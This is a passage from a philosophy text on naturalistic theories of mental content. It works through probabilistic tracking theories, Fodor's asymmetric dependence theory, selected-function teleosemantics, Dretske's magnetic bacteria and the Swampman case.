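- P(L given D) = 0.9 and P(L given no D) = 0.05
- P(R given L) = 0.95 and P(R given no L) = 0.02

Suppose also that the dog affects R only through the look. A dog is present on 2,000 out of 10,000 occasions, and it produces the look on 1,800 of those 2,000. On the 8,000 occasions without a dog, a fox or something else produces the look 400 times. The look occurs 2,200 times and leads to R 2,090 times. R also occurs on 156 of the 7,800 occasions without the look, so R occurs 2,246 times in all. A dog is present on 1,714 of those occasions.

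| Measure | Dog | Look |
|---|---|---|
| Forward reliability, P(R given S) | 0.857 | 0.95 |
| Backward reliability, P(S given R) | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| Mutual information | 1.93 bits | 2.08 bits |

R depends more strongly on the look than on the dog by every measure. Usher's second condition cannot make R represent the dog. It might exclude the look, if some earlier state in the visual system were better evidence of the look than R is. But the dog would still fail the first condition, because the look causes R more reliably than the dog does, so R would represent neither.

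Artiga and Sebastián describe a realistic case. Neuroscientists usually say that the fusiform face area, a brain region, represents faces. But its activity normally depends more strongly on earlier activity in the thalamus, which relays signals from the eyes, than on faces. A statistical theory then implies that the region represents the thalamus.

Sebastián and Artiga make a similar point in *Information and Metacognition* about seeing a red object move. The brain processes colour and motion separately before combining them, and the combined state will usually depend at least as strongly on the earlier motion state as on the object itself. If a state represents whatever it depends on most strongly, a perception of a moving red object may therefore count as a representation of another brain state. Some brain states plausibly do represent others, as when a person notices that she is seeing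 something red, so a theory needs to distinguish the two cases.

### Why the nearer cause wins

The dog loses because of a relation called screening off. The look screens off the dog from R if, once it is settled whether the look is present, the dog makes no further difference to the probability of R:

P(R given L and D) = P(R given L), and P(R given no L and D) = P(R given no L)

Causes often screen off earlier causes in this way. If R depends on a bark as well as a look, the look alone will not screen off the dog, but the look and the bark together may. Roche and Sober use an equation that holds whenever L screens off D from R:

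P(R given D) − P(R) = [(P(L given D) − P(L)) ÷ (1 − P(L))] × [P(R given L) − P(R)]

The left side is how much the dog raises the probability of R, and the last bracket is how much the look raises it. The fraction between them is below 1 unless dogs always produce the look, so the dog raises the probability of R by less than the look does. In the example, the look raises it by 0.725 and the fraction is 0.68 ÷ 0.78, or about 0.87, so the dog raises it by 0.632. Different figures would change the size of the gap, but the dog could never raise the probability of R by more than the look does.

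### Eight theories and two tests

Roche and Sober ask whether any purely probabilistic theory can solve both the disjunction problem and the distality problem. Such a theory determines R's content only from a set of possible causes and the probabilities that connect them with R.

The two tests are very easy to pass. In the disjunction test, the candidates are "dog", "fox" and "dog or fox". Nothing is both a dog and a fox, and R sometimes occurs with each animal. A theory passes if it selects "dog" alone for at least one possible set of probabilities. In the distality test, the candidates are an earlier cause, the dog and the retinal image. Each makes the later links in the chain more probable and screens off the links before it. Again, a theory needs to select the dog alone for only one set of probabilities, which need not be realistic. Passing is therefore weak evidence for a theory, but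 failing means that no set of probabilities would give the right answer.

They begin with eight formulations, two of which are equivalent and share a row here.

| R represents S if and only if | Disjunction test | Distality test |
|---|---|---|
| P(S given R) = 1 | Fails | Fails |
| P(R given S) = 1 | Passes | Fails |
| R and S each raise the other's probability | Passes | Fails |
| P(S given R) is the highest | Fails | Passes |
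| P(R given S) is the highest | Passes | Fails |
| P(S given R) − P(S) is the highest | Passes | Fails |
| P(R given S) − P(R) is the highest | Passes | Fails |

The last formulation always gives the same result as "P(R given S) is the highest", although Roche and Sober treat the two as different. Subtracting the same P(R) from every candidate's score cannot change their order.

Only the theory that selects the highest P(S given R) passes the distality test. A small change to the earlier example shows how. Suppose only a dog ever produces the look, so that P(L given no D) is 0. R now occurs on 1,874 of 10,000 occasions. The look is present on 1,710 of these and a dog on 1,714, because R occasionally occurs when a dog is present but hasn't produced the look. The dog now has slightly higher backward reliability, although the look still has higher forward reliability. The gap in backward reliability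 is wider in Roche and Sober's own example, at 0.676 for the dog, 0.637 for the earlier cause and 0.632 for the image.

Backward reliability helps "dog" here because it favours conditions that hold on more occasions. The same bias makes the theory fail the disjunction test, since it always ranks "dog or fox" above "dog". Forward reliability has the opposite bias. It averages over all occasions on which a condition holds, so adding foxes lowers the score, but it also favours narrow conditions close to R.

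Combining the theories does not help. Roche and Sober form 120 hybrids by joining two or more theories with "and", and another 120 by joining them with "or", and all 240 fail at least one test. An "and" hybrid can select the dog only if all its parts do, and any that includes the highest P(S given R) fails the disjunction test. An "or" hybrid accepts any content that one of its parts accepts, so it accepts the retinal image or the disjunction.

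Roche and Sober also try the standard correlation coefficient and the average mutual information used in information theory, but both fail the distality test. Average mutual information fails because, by a general theorem, R cannot carry more information about the dog than about an intermediate step that screens the dog off from R.

### An odd measure that passes

One of the measures they try does pass both tests. It selects the condition with the highest value of:

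P(S given R)² − P(S)²

Roche and Sober admit that this is "a rather strange-looking measure" and that they have no reason for squaring the probabilities instead of cubing them. They include it to show that their result does not rule out every purely probabilistic theory.

Its success on disjunction depends on an oddity in the test. In the probabilities that Roche and Sober use, R makes a fox less likely, lowering its probability from 0.649 to 0.216. But foxes are a problem in the first place because they tend to cause R. Roche and Sober therefore propose a stronger test in which both dogs and foxes raise the probability of R. Suppose R raises the probability of a dog from p to a and the probability of a fox from q to b. The score for "dog or fox" is then:

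(a + b)² − (p + q)² = (a² − p²) + (b² − q²) + 2(ab − pq)

The first term on the right is the score for "dog", and the other two are positive, so the disjunction always scores higher than "dog". If R raises the probability of a dog from 0.2 to 0.6 and of a fox from 0.1 to 0.2, "dog" scores 0.32 and "dog or fox" scores 0.55. Two of the theories that passed the original test also fail the stronger one. If both animals raise the probability of R, then so does "dog or fox", and its value of P(S given R) − P(S) is the sum of the values for the two animals. Theories based on forward reliability still pass, as long as dogs cause R more reliably than foxes do.

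### Restricting the candidates

Roche and Sober's result applies only to theories that rely on probabilities alone, and they do not claim that probabilities are irrelevant to content. Rupert's theory also requires that whatever a state represents be a natural kind. If retinal images are not a natural kind, they are excluded, and the dog no longer has to be compared with them. But Rupert counts as natural any kind that is useful in a successful science, as long as the science does not itself explain things in terms of content, and the sciences of vision have many uses for patterns of light and neural firing. Artiga and Sebastián add that a stricter definition would wrongly rule out representing light and the states of one's own brain, which people sometimes do.

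Eliasmith recognizes that R probably depends most strongly on whichever neural state passes activity to it, so he adds a restriction that excludes any cause belonging to the brain's own computation of R. Under this rule, the face area would not represent the thalamus. Sebastián and Artiga object that many people define computation as the processing of representations. On that definition, one would need to know which states are representations before applying the rule. Statistical dependence cannot identify them, because everything depends statistically on its causes, whether or not it represents anything. The rule would also imply that no brain state can represent another state that helps to compute it. And it does not exclude causes outside the brain, such as the light that reaches the eye from a dog.

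## Asymmetric dependence between causes

A woman may think of a dog because she sees one, because she mistakes a distant fox for one, or because somebody mentions Fido. She is thinking of a dog each time, but a dog causes the thought only in the first case. Fodor called this the robustness of meaning, and it led him to stop looking for conditions in which only dogs can cause R. His theory, introduced in *Psychosemantics* (1987) and revised in *A Theory of Content* (1990), allows R any number of causes, strong or weak. It singles out one of them as what R represents by how the causal connections depend on each other. Foxes cause R only because dogs do, but dogs would cause R even if foxes did not.

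### The theory and its revision

Cohen, in *Information and Content*, gives the conditions in their 1990 form. R has the content S if:

1. it is a law that Ss cause R;
2. Ss have actually caused some occurrences of R; and
3. for every other kind of thing Q that actually causes R, the law that Qs cause R depends asymmetrically on the law that Ss cause R.

The fox law depends asymmetrically on the dog law if foxes would not cause R unless dogs did, while dogs would still cause R if foxes did not. Like the laws of geology, these laws hold only when other things are equal, so a dog that nobody notices in a dark room is not an exception. The dependence must hold between the connections as they stand at a single time, so the order in which the person acquired them doesn't matter.

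The 1987 version, which *Staving Off Catastrophe* (Jones, Mulaire and Stich, 1991) quotes at length, was about causal routes, whereas the later version is about laws. The 1987 version also lacked condition 2, which Fodor added to deal with things that nobody could ever tell apart. Boghossian, in *Naturalizing Content*, imagines a substance, ABC, that differs chemically from water but shows the difference only in gravity too strong for any human to survive. Suppose ABC exists only on Pluto. In every situation a person could reach, ABC would cause her thoughts of water just as water does, so a theory based only on laws would imply that those thoughts mean "water or ABC". Condition 2 excludes ABC because ABC has never caused any of those thoughts.

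Condition 2 prevents Fodor from explaining thoughts of unicorns by a law, because no unicorn has ever caused anything. He has to treat those thoughts as built from simpler representations. The condition also fails to remove the original difficulty. Boghossian supposes that traces of ABC turn up in lakes and rivers on Earth. ABC then causes some thoughts of water and so meets the condition, but it still seems to be an impurity and not part of what those thoughts are about.

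### Breaking the laws

The way to test the theory is to imagine that one law fails and see which others fail with it. For the woman at dusk, both animals act on R through the same doggy look:

dog → look → R

fox at dusk → look → R

Suppose she learns to recognize foxes by their gait, so the law that foxes cause R fails. Dogs still cause R. But if the law that dogs cause R fails, foxes should stop causing R too, because they cause it only by looking like dogs. The fox law therefore depends on the dog law and not the reverse, so R means "dog". R doesn't mean "dog or fox" either. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the law that dogs or foxes cause R would fail if dogs stopped causing R, but dogs might still cause R if that law failed.

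Cummins works through a similar case with mice and shrews in *Covariance II* and finds that the result depends on where one imagines the break.

| Broken link | Do dogs still cause R? | Do foxes still cause R? |
|---|---|---|
| Look → R | No | No |
| Dog → look | No | Yes |
| Fox → look | Yes | No |

Fodor needs the first row when he tests the dog law and the third when he tests the fox law. If the dog law failed because a disease changed how dogs look, foxes would still cause R. Cummins admits that Fodor could set a separate rule for each test, but he thinks a theory that needs such rules would at best match the right contents without explaining them.

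In *Setting Asymmetric Dependence Straight*, Greenberg turns this into a general objection. Dogs cause R through a mechanism with a part that the other causes of R don't share, so a change to that part alone would remove the dog law and leave the other laws intact. Fodor's fallback is that he offers only sufficient conditions, so he has to show only how a state could mean "dog", not how any actual state does. Greenberg replies that the laws have to depend on each other in the right way in actual thinkers. The fallback protects the modest claim that meaning could in principle have a natural basis, but it doesn't explain the content of anyone's actual thoughts.

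Fodor's theory handles the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" better than Stampe's does. If the woman had never learned that Fido is a dog's name, the question would not cause R, but dogs still would. If dogs did not cause R, the question would plausibly cause some other state instead. The same reasoning applies to thoughts that lead to other thoughts, as when thinking about platypuses leads someone to think about cows.

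Pavlov's bell shows why the dependence has to hold at a single time rather than across a history of learning. Food makes a dog salivate, and after training a bell does too, but only because food did first. If this historical dependence counted, salivation would mean "food". Fodor can answer that once training is over, the bell's effect no longer depends on food's. If food stopped making the dog salivate now, the bell would still do so, at least for a while. The same answer applies to someone who learned about aardvarks entirely from pictures. Her thoughts of aardvarks began with the pictures, but Fodor holds that pictures now cause them only because aardvarks would.

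Cummins calls this restriction ad hoc and describes a girl, Broomhilda, whose tribe needs a mouse for a potion. Mice are so rare that she has never seen one and practises on shrews. She trains only because her tribe needs a mouse, and she could respond to a mouse only because she trained on shrews, so neither connection seems more basic. Yet her thought is surely about mice, since she knows that shrews don't work in the potion. Fodor can reply that her present dispositions favour mice, but this doesn't help his theory from 1990 on, because no mouse has ever caused her thought and so it fails condition 2. As the conditions are only sufficient, the theory doesn't give her thought the wrong content, but it can't explain why the thought is about mice.

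### Electrodes, images and lookalikes

An electrode in the right place would activate R whether or not dogs did. The electrode law therefore doesn't depend on the dog law, and condition 3 fails. Adams and Aizawa raised this objection, which they call the pathologies problem, and in *Fodorian semantics, pathologies, and "Block's problem"* (1993) they defend it as a real threat to Fodor's view. The word "actually" in condition 3 gives him a partial reply, because most people never have electrodes in their brains. But some people take LSD or develop tumours. If a drug once activated R in someone, the theory would no longer assign R any content in her, and it is hard to believe that a single dose could make such a difference.

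Retinal images cause R in everyone who sees a dog. Suppose, unrealistically, that dogs always produce the same image. If that image stopped causing R, dogs would stop causing R too. If dogs came to look different, they would no longer cause R, but the original image still would. The law that dogs cause R therefore depends asymmetrically on the law that the image causes R, so the theory implies that R means the image.

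Fodor replies, in a passage Boghossian quotes, that there is no such single image, nor even a complete list of them. Someone who knows enough can recognize a cow from the barest glimpse or whiff, so almost any pattern at the senses could lead to a thought of a cow. The disjunction of these patterns would be open-ended, and Fodor denies that such a disjunction can be the content of a simple representation. Adams and Aizawa dispute his reasoning in *Fodor's Asymmetric Causal Dependency Theory and Proximal Projections* (1997).

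Even if the reply succeeds, it only removes the images as candidates for R's content and doesn't make the dog law basic. When one image loses its effect, dogs still cause R through the others, so the dog law doesn't depend on any one image law. But no image law depends on the dog law either, because a change in how dogs look would leave every image just as able to cause R. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, there may then be no law on which all the others depend, in which case R has no content under the theory. Boghossian accepts for the sake of argument that only distal causes count. Under that rule, "dog" can meet the theory's condition, but the rule assumes a solution to the distality problem.

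Boghossian also uses Fodor's point about recognition against him. He argues that the theory needs a possible situation in which only dogs cause R, and that this situation must be closer to the actual one than any in which only other things cause R. Fodor had criticized his rivals for relying on such situations, though he adds that his own, unlike theirs, would break actual laws. But almost anything can cause almost any thought in a person with suitable beliefs. Someone who is sure that Australia has no currawongs may see a currawong there and think "magpie". To describe a situation in which only magpies cause that thought, one would have to exclude every belief that could lead to such a mistake. The list of these beliefs is endless, and a theory of content may not identify them by what they are about.

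Lookalikes cause a different problem. Before chemists could distinguish jadeite from nephrite, anything that stopped one from causing thoughts of jade would have stopped the other. The laws linking each mineral to those thoughts depended on each other, so neither was basic. According to the encyclopedia's argument, "jade" fails as well, because the law about jade would break if either of the narrower laws did. This example isn't the most worrying, since it was never clear that people were mistaken about either mineral. Jones and colleagues give a clearer case of error, in which a film studio disguises a donkey so well that a man takes it for a horse even on careful inspection. Any damage to his perception that stopped the donkey from affecting him would probably stop horses from affecting him too. So on Fodor's theory he is not mistaken in the required way, although he plainly believes that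 a donkey is a horse.

Cohen mentions properties that necessarily occur together, such as being an aardvark and being an undetached part of an aardvark. Neither of the laws linking these properties to a mental symbol could fail without the other, and by 1994 Fodor was relying on inferences between thoughts to distinguish such contents.

### What makes foxes depend on dogs?

R is a pattern of neural firing that many things could produce, so something must explain why foxes produce it only because dogs do. The obvious explanation is that R means "dog" and the woman mistakes the fox for a dog, but this uses R's content to explain the dependence that was supposed to explain R's content. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Seager, Adams and Aizawa, and others made this objection during the 1990s. Cummins had already complained in 1989 that Fodor had the order of explanation backwards.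 When a shrew causes a thought of a mouse, the thought is false because it means "mouse", and it might well mean that even if the two causal connections were equally basic.

Fodor's own argument for the dependence starts from truth and falsity. In 1987 he reasoned that nobody can say falsely that something is a horse unless there is already a way of saying it truly, and that the reverse doesn't hold. He then restated the point in causal terms. This invites the charge that the dependence itself consists in facts about truth and falsity. He could reply that these facts are only evidence for the dependence. That is a fair reply, but he still has to say what the dependence consists in.

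Putnam, in *A Theory of Reference*, doubts that Fodor can use conditionals to explain asymmetric dependence. If asked what would happen if cats didn't cause people to use the word "cat", Putnam would want to know what situation was meant. The natural answer is one in which "cat" refers to something else, and then pictures of cats wouldn't prompt the word either. But Fodor can't give that answer without assuming what he wants to explain. If he insists that the conditional is simply true, others of the same kind count against him. People who pretend to be soldiers cause others to use the word "soldier". If they didn't, Putnam suggests, that would almost certainly be because the word meant something else, and then real soldiers wouldn't cause its use either, so the dependence would run both ways. Fodor could imagine people who never mistake a pretender for a soldier, but they would be very unlike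 us.

Putnam also objects to Fodor's use of "cause". The past behaviour of English speakers contributes to every present use of "cat". The word would not exist without that behaviour, but the behaviour would still contribute to uses of the word even if cats did not. On Fodor's account, past behaviour is therefore more basic than cats. To avoid this result, Fodor has to mean "cause" in the everyday sense, in which people pick out one factor and treat the rest as background. Putnam argues that this choice depends on their interests, and that interests are themselves about things. This objection seems weaker than the one about conditionals. Past speakers contribute to the use of every English word, whereas the presence of a cat affects which word someone uses. Fodor could use that difference to exclude past speakers without mentioning anyone's interests.

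Fodor's fullest answer to the charge of circularity concerns water and XYZ, an imaginary substance that looks like water but has a different chemistry. A person's thought of water would respond to either. Fodor compares two changes to the actual situation, in both of which she can always tell the substances apart. After one change, her thought responds only to water, and after the other, only to XYZ. He claims that the second requires changing something extra, because she is actually disposed to apply the thought only to things of the same kind as her local samples. He admits that this disposition is an intention, but the theory only requires that it be counted as one more thing to change, which can be done without describing it as an intention.

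His 1987 account of thoughts about protons works similarly. Physicists track protons by making inferences, which themselves involve contentful states, but Fodor thought it enough that protons control the right internal state, by whatever means. Jones and colleagues test this with a story about islanders who find a proton detector on the beach and take its red light as one of many signs of a god called Jaf. Protons now reliably cause thoughts of Jaf, but those thoughts are surely not about protons. The story is effective against the claim that reliable control is enough, but less so against asymmetric dependence, because the other signs of Jaf don't depend on protons and condition 3 therefore fails.

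Fodor is right that a definition isn't circular merely because the things it picks out also have content. But Boghossian argues that this definition may pick out the wrong things. Suppose a tiny change in the tissue of the nose would make XYZ smell foul, while making water equally easy to recognize would take large changes in people and their surroundings. Two small changes, one to the nose and one to the intention, would then make the thought respond only to XYZ, while making it respond only to water would take a large change. The XYZ situation may therefore be closer in purely physical terms, in which case the thought would mean "XYZ". Fodor could avoid this by giving changes of intention more weight, but he would have to identify them as intentions, so his definition would still depend on the intentional facts it was meant to avoid mentioning.

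Cohen finds a similar problem in the clause "other things being equal". Looking through a microscope stops aardvarks from causing thoughts of aardvarks, but a person has to look through one for paramecia to cause thoughts of paramecia. Which conditions must be equal seems to depend on what the thought is about.

In the fox case, one dependence can be explained without mentioning content. Dogs and foxes both cause R through the doggy look, so the wiring of the visual system is enough to explain why both connections fail if the look stops causing R. But since both connections depend on the look, this explanation gives dogs no priority over foxes.

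At times Fodor suggests that the dependence between laws might be a basic fact that conditionals describe only roughly. It would then need no further explanation, though Cohen notes that supposed counterexamples would be even harder to assess. The suggestion is hard to reconcile with Fodor's reason for wanting a theory of content. He thought that if physicists ever completed their list of the basic properties of things, spin and charge would probably be on it but aboutness would not. Aboutness therefore had to be "really something else". But a basic fact that foxes cause a brain state only because dogs do is no more likely than aboutness to be on that list.

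## Selected functions and the history they require

Fodor needed to explain, without relying on R's content, why foxes cause R only because dogs do, and he never clearly succeeded. Biological functions might offer another way to give dogs priority. A stopped heart still has the function of pumping blood, although nobody intended it to pump. If R has the function of registering dogs in the same sense, then something has gone wrong when a fox causes it, however often foxes do so. Teleosemantic theories explain content at least partly by functions, and most take a trait's function to be the effect for which selection kept it.

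### What a trait is for

Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise. Ancestral hearts did both, but only pumping seems to be what hearts are for. Neander (1991), in *Functions as Selected Effects*, defends the view that the difference lies in the past. On her definition, the function of an item X in an organism O is to do whatever meets two conditions:

1. items of X's type did it, and it contributed to the inclusive fitness of O's ancestors (roughly, their success in passing on their genes, including through relatives); and
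2. it caused natural selection to favour the genotype that produces X.

Pumping meets both conditions. The noise presumably meets neither, because ancestors with silent hearts would have done just as well.

Functions of this kind help to explain why a trait exists. Garson gives the example of zebra stripes, whose function, on the leading theory, is to deter biting flies. This effect can explain why zebras have stripes today because earlier stripes kept flies off earlier zebras and so helped striped zebras to leave more offspring.

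The same appeal to history explains how something can have a function that it fails to perform. A trait keeps the function its past gave it even if its present condition prevents it from performing that function. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a damaged pineal gland may be unable to secrete the hormone melatonin, but secreting it is still the gland's function. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Teleological Theories of Mental Content* distinguishes this sort of inability from mere malfunctioning. When the woman takes a fox for a dog, her visual system is still able to respond to dogs as it should, but it goes wrong on this occasion.

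A trait can lose a function it was once selected for. A penguin's flippers no longer have the function of flight, although its ancestors' forelimbs did. Several philosophers therefore hold that only recent selection determines a trait's function. This includes selection that maintains a trait by removing harmful mutations.

Before Neander wrote, Cummins had proposed a rival account in *Functional Analysis* (1975). He questioned the assumption, then almost universal among philosophers, that scientists ascribe a function to an item in order to explain why it is there. On his account, a part's function is its contribution to some complex activity of the system that a scientist is analysing. The heart's function is to pump because pumping contributes to circulation, whatever the heart's history. Defenders of selected functions agree that biologists analyse systems in this way. But if a part's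 functions are some of the things it is now disposed to do, it cannot have a function that it is unable to perform. Garson points out that a crushed kneecap that no longer lets the knee extend would then not be malfunctioning, but only supporting different activities from before.

Some philosophers who favour Cummins's approach reply that a part malfunctions when it behaves in a statistically unusual way for its type. On this view, if a disease damaged nearly everyone's pineal gland, the damaged glands would count as normal. A theory of content built on such functions would similarly imply that a mistake no longer counts as one if enough people make it.

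### Temperature or pressure

The height of a column of mercury in a glass tube can depend on both the temperature and the pressure of the air. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this example to show what functions could add to tracking. People can use the tube as a thermometer or a pressure gauge, and its causal connections are the same either way. Suppose the pressure changes but the temperature does not, and the mercury moves. The reading is now wrong if the tube is a thermometer but right if it is a pressure gauge.

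Unlike the coin in Fodor's pocket, the mercury column has a function that determines which of two things it represents. But it has that function only because people assigned it, and a theory of content cannot rely on functions assigned in this way.

If R's function is to register dogs, its other causes are easy to exclude from its content. Foxes, drugs, electrodes and questions about Fido may all cause R, but it isn't R's function to register them. The encyclopedia suggests that functions also exclude the retinal image, because what matters to an animal is the world, not the state of its senses. This last exclusion is less convincing, since an animal can respond to a dog only by responding to what reaches its senses.

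### Where functions come from

Natural selection could give a function to the neurons that make a rabbit freeze when a dog comes near. Suppose a mutation first connects these neurons to the eyes in a few rabbits. Dogs notice these rabbits less often, so more of them survive, and their offspring inherit the connection. Over many generations, their descendants displace the other rabbits. Each step is causal and requires no one to intend anything.

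Natural selection is a less likely source of functions for most human concepts. It may shape the brain's size and division into regions, but Fodor doubts that it works on anything as detailed as the firing of particular neurons in the presence of dogs. Brains are too plastic for that and vary too much between individuals. If each concept got its function directly from evolution, people would also need innate ideas of cars, skyscrapers and movie stars.

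Learning can produce functions within one lifetime. In Garson's example, a baby finds that a piercing cry brings its father more often than a softer one. This success strengthens the baby's disposition to make the piercing cry, and attracting the father becomes the function of that disposition. Training a machine may be the same kind of process.

Garson also counts selection among neural connections as a source of functions. Neurons do not reproduce, so they cannot undergo natural selection as Neander describes it. But some neurons and connections last longer than others because of what they do. Garson therefore defines a trait's function as an activity that caused either its differential reproduction or its differential retention in a population.

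This wider definition seems to give functions to things that have none. On a beach, hard rocks outlast soft ones, but a rock that wears away hasn't malfunctioned. Garson first answered that the rocks don't form a population, because one rock's erosion doesn't affect the others. His critics then described rocks that grind against each other in a heap, a rockfall or a tumbling machine. His latest definition requires the members of a population to affect each other's prospects by using a common resource, which rocks don't do. He adds that theories based on reproduction face a similar problem. Clay crystals can probably undergo a form of natural selection, but a crystal that fails to split isn't defective.

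*Populations of Neurons and Rocks?* (2023) objects that retention is at best a marginal source of functions, because it explains only why one individual lasted longer, not how a trait spread. This objection matters less for content than for biology. A theory of content needs to explain why a state has its current role in a particular animal's brain, and the survival of one connection over others can help explain that.

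A more conservative argument reaches the same result. Ruth Millikan, whose theory of content relies on selected functions, holds that a new item can derive a function from the mechanism that produced it. Brandon Conley applies this to the brain. If the mechanism that prunes neural connections has the evolved function of keeping useful ones, the connections that remain have derived functions, even though they never reproduced.

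If evolution and learning can both confer functions, those functions may conflict. The brain's reward system could have the evolved function of pursuing food and the learned function of pursuing cocaine. Garson accepts such conflicts and points out that selection at different levels, such as the individual and the group, can also produce them. For a theory of content, this means that one state might have two contents, one true and the other false.

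### The function of indicating

Dretske combined selected functions with his earlier work on information. By 1986 he held that R represents S if R has the function of indicating S. Indicating something means carrying information about it in the strict sense of his 1981 book, so R cannot indicate a dog when no dog is there. But R can have the function of indicating dogs and fail to perform it, and then it misrepresents.

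Dretske's 1988 book, *Explaining Behavior*, describes how learning could give an internal state the function of indicating something. Suppose that a state R indicates dogs but does not yet affect what an animal does. The animal happens to climb a tree when R occurs, and it escapes. After several such escapes, R regularly makes it climb. Learning has made R a cause of climbing because R indicated dogs, so what R indicated helps explain why the animal climbs. R now also has the function of indicating dogs. Lockery and Stich (1989) complain that Dretske is interested in simple cases like this mainly as models of human thought. They argue that such models yield little insight into human thought, and that using them this way hides how different kinds of representation may be from one another.

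The theory gives Dretske a partial answer to Fodor's question about the fox that a child could have met during training but didn't. A selected function depends on what actually happened, and no fox played any part in the child's learning. But learning can recruit R for indicating dogs only if R already indicated dogs. If a fox would have caused R in the training conditions, R did not indicate dogs, so Dretske still has to use channel conditions to exclude the fox.

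### The magnetic bacteria

Some ocean bacteria cannot survive in oxygen-rich water. They contain magnetosomes, tiny magnets that turn the whole bacterium to line up with the surrounding magnetic field. In northern seas the Earth's field slopes downwards towards magnetic north, so a bacterium that swims in that direction moves down into the sediment on the ocean floor, where there is little oxygen.

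Holding a bar magnet nearby can turn the bacteria around and lead them up to their death. Dretske was looking for "nature's way of making a mistake", an error that did not depend on anyone's interpretation, and the bacteria seem to provide one. Magnetosomes exist because they brought earlier bacteria to oxygen-free sediment, so their alignment, R, plausibly has the function of indicating where such sediment lies. Near the bar magnet, R occurs but the sediment is in the other direction.

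Dretske saw that this function could be described in other ways. The magnetosomes brought earlier bacteria to the sediment by lining up with geomagnetic north, and they did that by responding to the local field. Their function could be to indicate the direction of the sediment, of geomagnetic north or of the local field. The bacteria need to reach the sediment, but magnetosomes could meet that need by indicating only the direction of the field, since in northern seas the field leads to the sediment.

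The bar magnet separates some of the candidates. Moving a northern bacterium to southern seas, where magnetic north slopes upwards, separates the others.

| What R might represent | Near the bar magnet | In southern seas |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen-free sediment lies this way | False | False |
| Geomagnetic north lies this way | False | True |
| The local magnetic field points this way | True | True |

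If R represents the direction of the local field, the bacterium has made no mistake in either case. It dies because its surroundings have changed, as a person might die after correctly reading a signpost that someone had moved. Selection cannot determine which description is correct, because the three conditions occurred together in the waters where these bacteria evolved.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this mainly as a case of the distality problem. It is also a case of correlated proxies, because the sediment doesn't cause R. The magnetosomes would point the same way if the ocean floor were bare rock. Dretske can still say that R indicates the sediment, because his definition requires only that S and R occur together for some reason other than coincidence.

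Feser (2010) mentions a further difficulty that Dretske acknowledged. The sediment is a candidate because the bacteria need it, but people think about many things they have no biological need for. Dretske thought he might be able to extend the account to such thoughts, and he considered the uncertainty about functions more serious.

### Learning new signs

Concluding that bacteria represent nothing would not be a serious problem. But if people saw dogs only through a single kind of image, the same reasoning would leave it open whether an internal state R represents the dog or the image. Dretske's solution, which Garson sets out step by step, is to consider animals that can detect the same thing in more than one way.

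Dretske accepts that if an organism has only one detector, as the bacteria do, there is no principled way to choose between the distal and proximal conditions.

Suppose next that a kangaroo rat can detect rattlesnakes by sight or by sound, and that either is enough to produce R. R then represents neither the look of a snake alone nor the sound alone, because each can cause it without the other. The snake itself seems to be the natural candidate, but R could still represent the disjunction "snake-look or snake-sound". A bacterium that also had a light sensor would raise the same problem, because its state might represent "magnetic north or reduced light".

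Finally, suppose that the rat can learn new signs of snakes. After some encounters it associates a certain smell with snakes, and the smell begins to cause R. Later it may learn other signs. No fixed list of looks, sounds and smells then covers everything that causes R over the rat's life, but all of these causes are signs of snakes. Dretske concludes that R represents the snake, and that only an animal that can keep learning new signs in this way has states with determinate content.

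Barry Loewer, Daniel Dennett and Neander have all disputed parts of this solution. One worry is that the list of signs is finite at any one time. R might represent "look or sound" this year and "look, sound or smell" next year, so Dretske needs a reason to think that R's content stays the same while the list grows. Garson later defended a version of the idea meant to avoid this worry. One proximal description also stays the same throughout, namely "a stimulus of some type that learning has connected with R". Dretske could answer that learning connects these stimuli with R only because they accompany snakes. That is true, but the bacteria's ancestors likewise benefited from following the field only because it led to sediment, and Dretske did not think this settled what their magnetosomes indicate.

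The learning requirement also excludes too much. Innate perceptual systems produce some representations without learning, and some psychologists think a few basic concepts are innate as well. On Dretske's 1986 proposal, none of these could be definitely mistaken unless the animal could also learn new signs for the same thing. By 1988 he seems to have given up learning as a general requirement for determinate content, while still requiring it for content that explains behaviour. Without the general requirement, he again has no explanation of how innate perceptual states represent things in the world instead of the stimuli that reach the senses.

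### Swampman

Theories based on selected functions make content depend on the past, so two beings who are now exactly alike can differ in what they think, or in whether they think at all. In 1987 Donald Davidson described an extreme case, in which particles in a swamp come together by chance to form an exact physical duplicate of him. This duplicate, Swampman, walks and talks as Davidson does, but he has no ancestors, has never learned anything, and was not copied from Davidson. On these theories, his parts therefore have no selected functions and his brain states represent nothing. When he produces the sounds "It is raining", he has no belief that could be true or false.

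Most people find this very hard to accept. A defender can make it slightly easier to accept by pointing out that learning confers functions, so if Swampman survives, some of his brain states could acquire functions, and therefore contents, as he learns. But he would still start out with no thoughts, even though he would act exactly as if he had them.

The problem affects any theory that requires R to have had certain causes, including the later version of Fodor's. *Prinz's Theory of Conceptual Content* (Artiga 2012) describes Jesse Prinz's attempt to avoid it. Prinz's first condition for R to represent dogs is that dogs would cause R in all the nearest possible situations where the person has R, which may well be true of Swampman. But on that condition alone, a thought of water would also be about any lookalike that would cause it. Prinz therefore adds that R represents only what first caused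 it. Nothing outside Swampman has caused his states, so this second condition leaves them without content again. Prinz needed history to exclude the lookalikes, which suggests that a theory without it would have difficulty excluding them.

Neander first replied to such cases in 1991, arguing that they mislead us. In nature, anything as intricately organized as an eye is the product of selection. We are so used to inferring a function from such organization that we do it even in an imaginary case where the inference fails. This explains well why people would ascribe functions to Swampman's eyes. It explains less well why they would ascribe thoughts to him, because people don't usually conclude that someone is thinking by first working out what the parts of her brain are for.

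In 1996 Millikan and Neander both compared a Swampman with thoughts to water without H₂O. Water is H₂O, so water without H₂O was never possible, although in 1700 it was natural to suppose that it was. If having content consists in having a certain history, then a Swampman with thoughts is also impossible, even though he seems easy to imagine. Other biological categories already depend on history. For example, nothing can be someone's offspring just by having the right physical structure. This reply shows that intuitions about Swampman cannot refute an otherwise well-supported theory. It doesn't support the theory, and chemists had much stronger evidence about water than anyone has about content.

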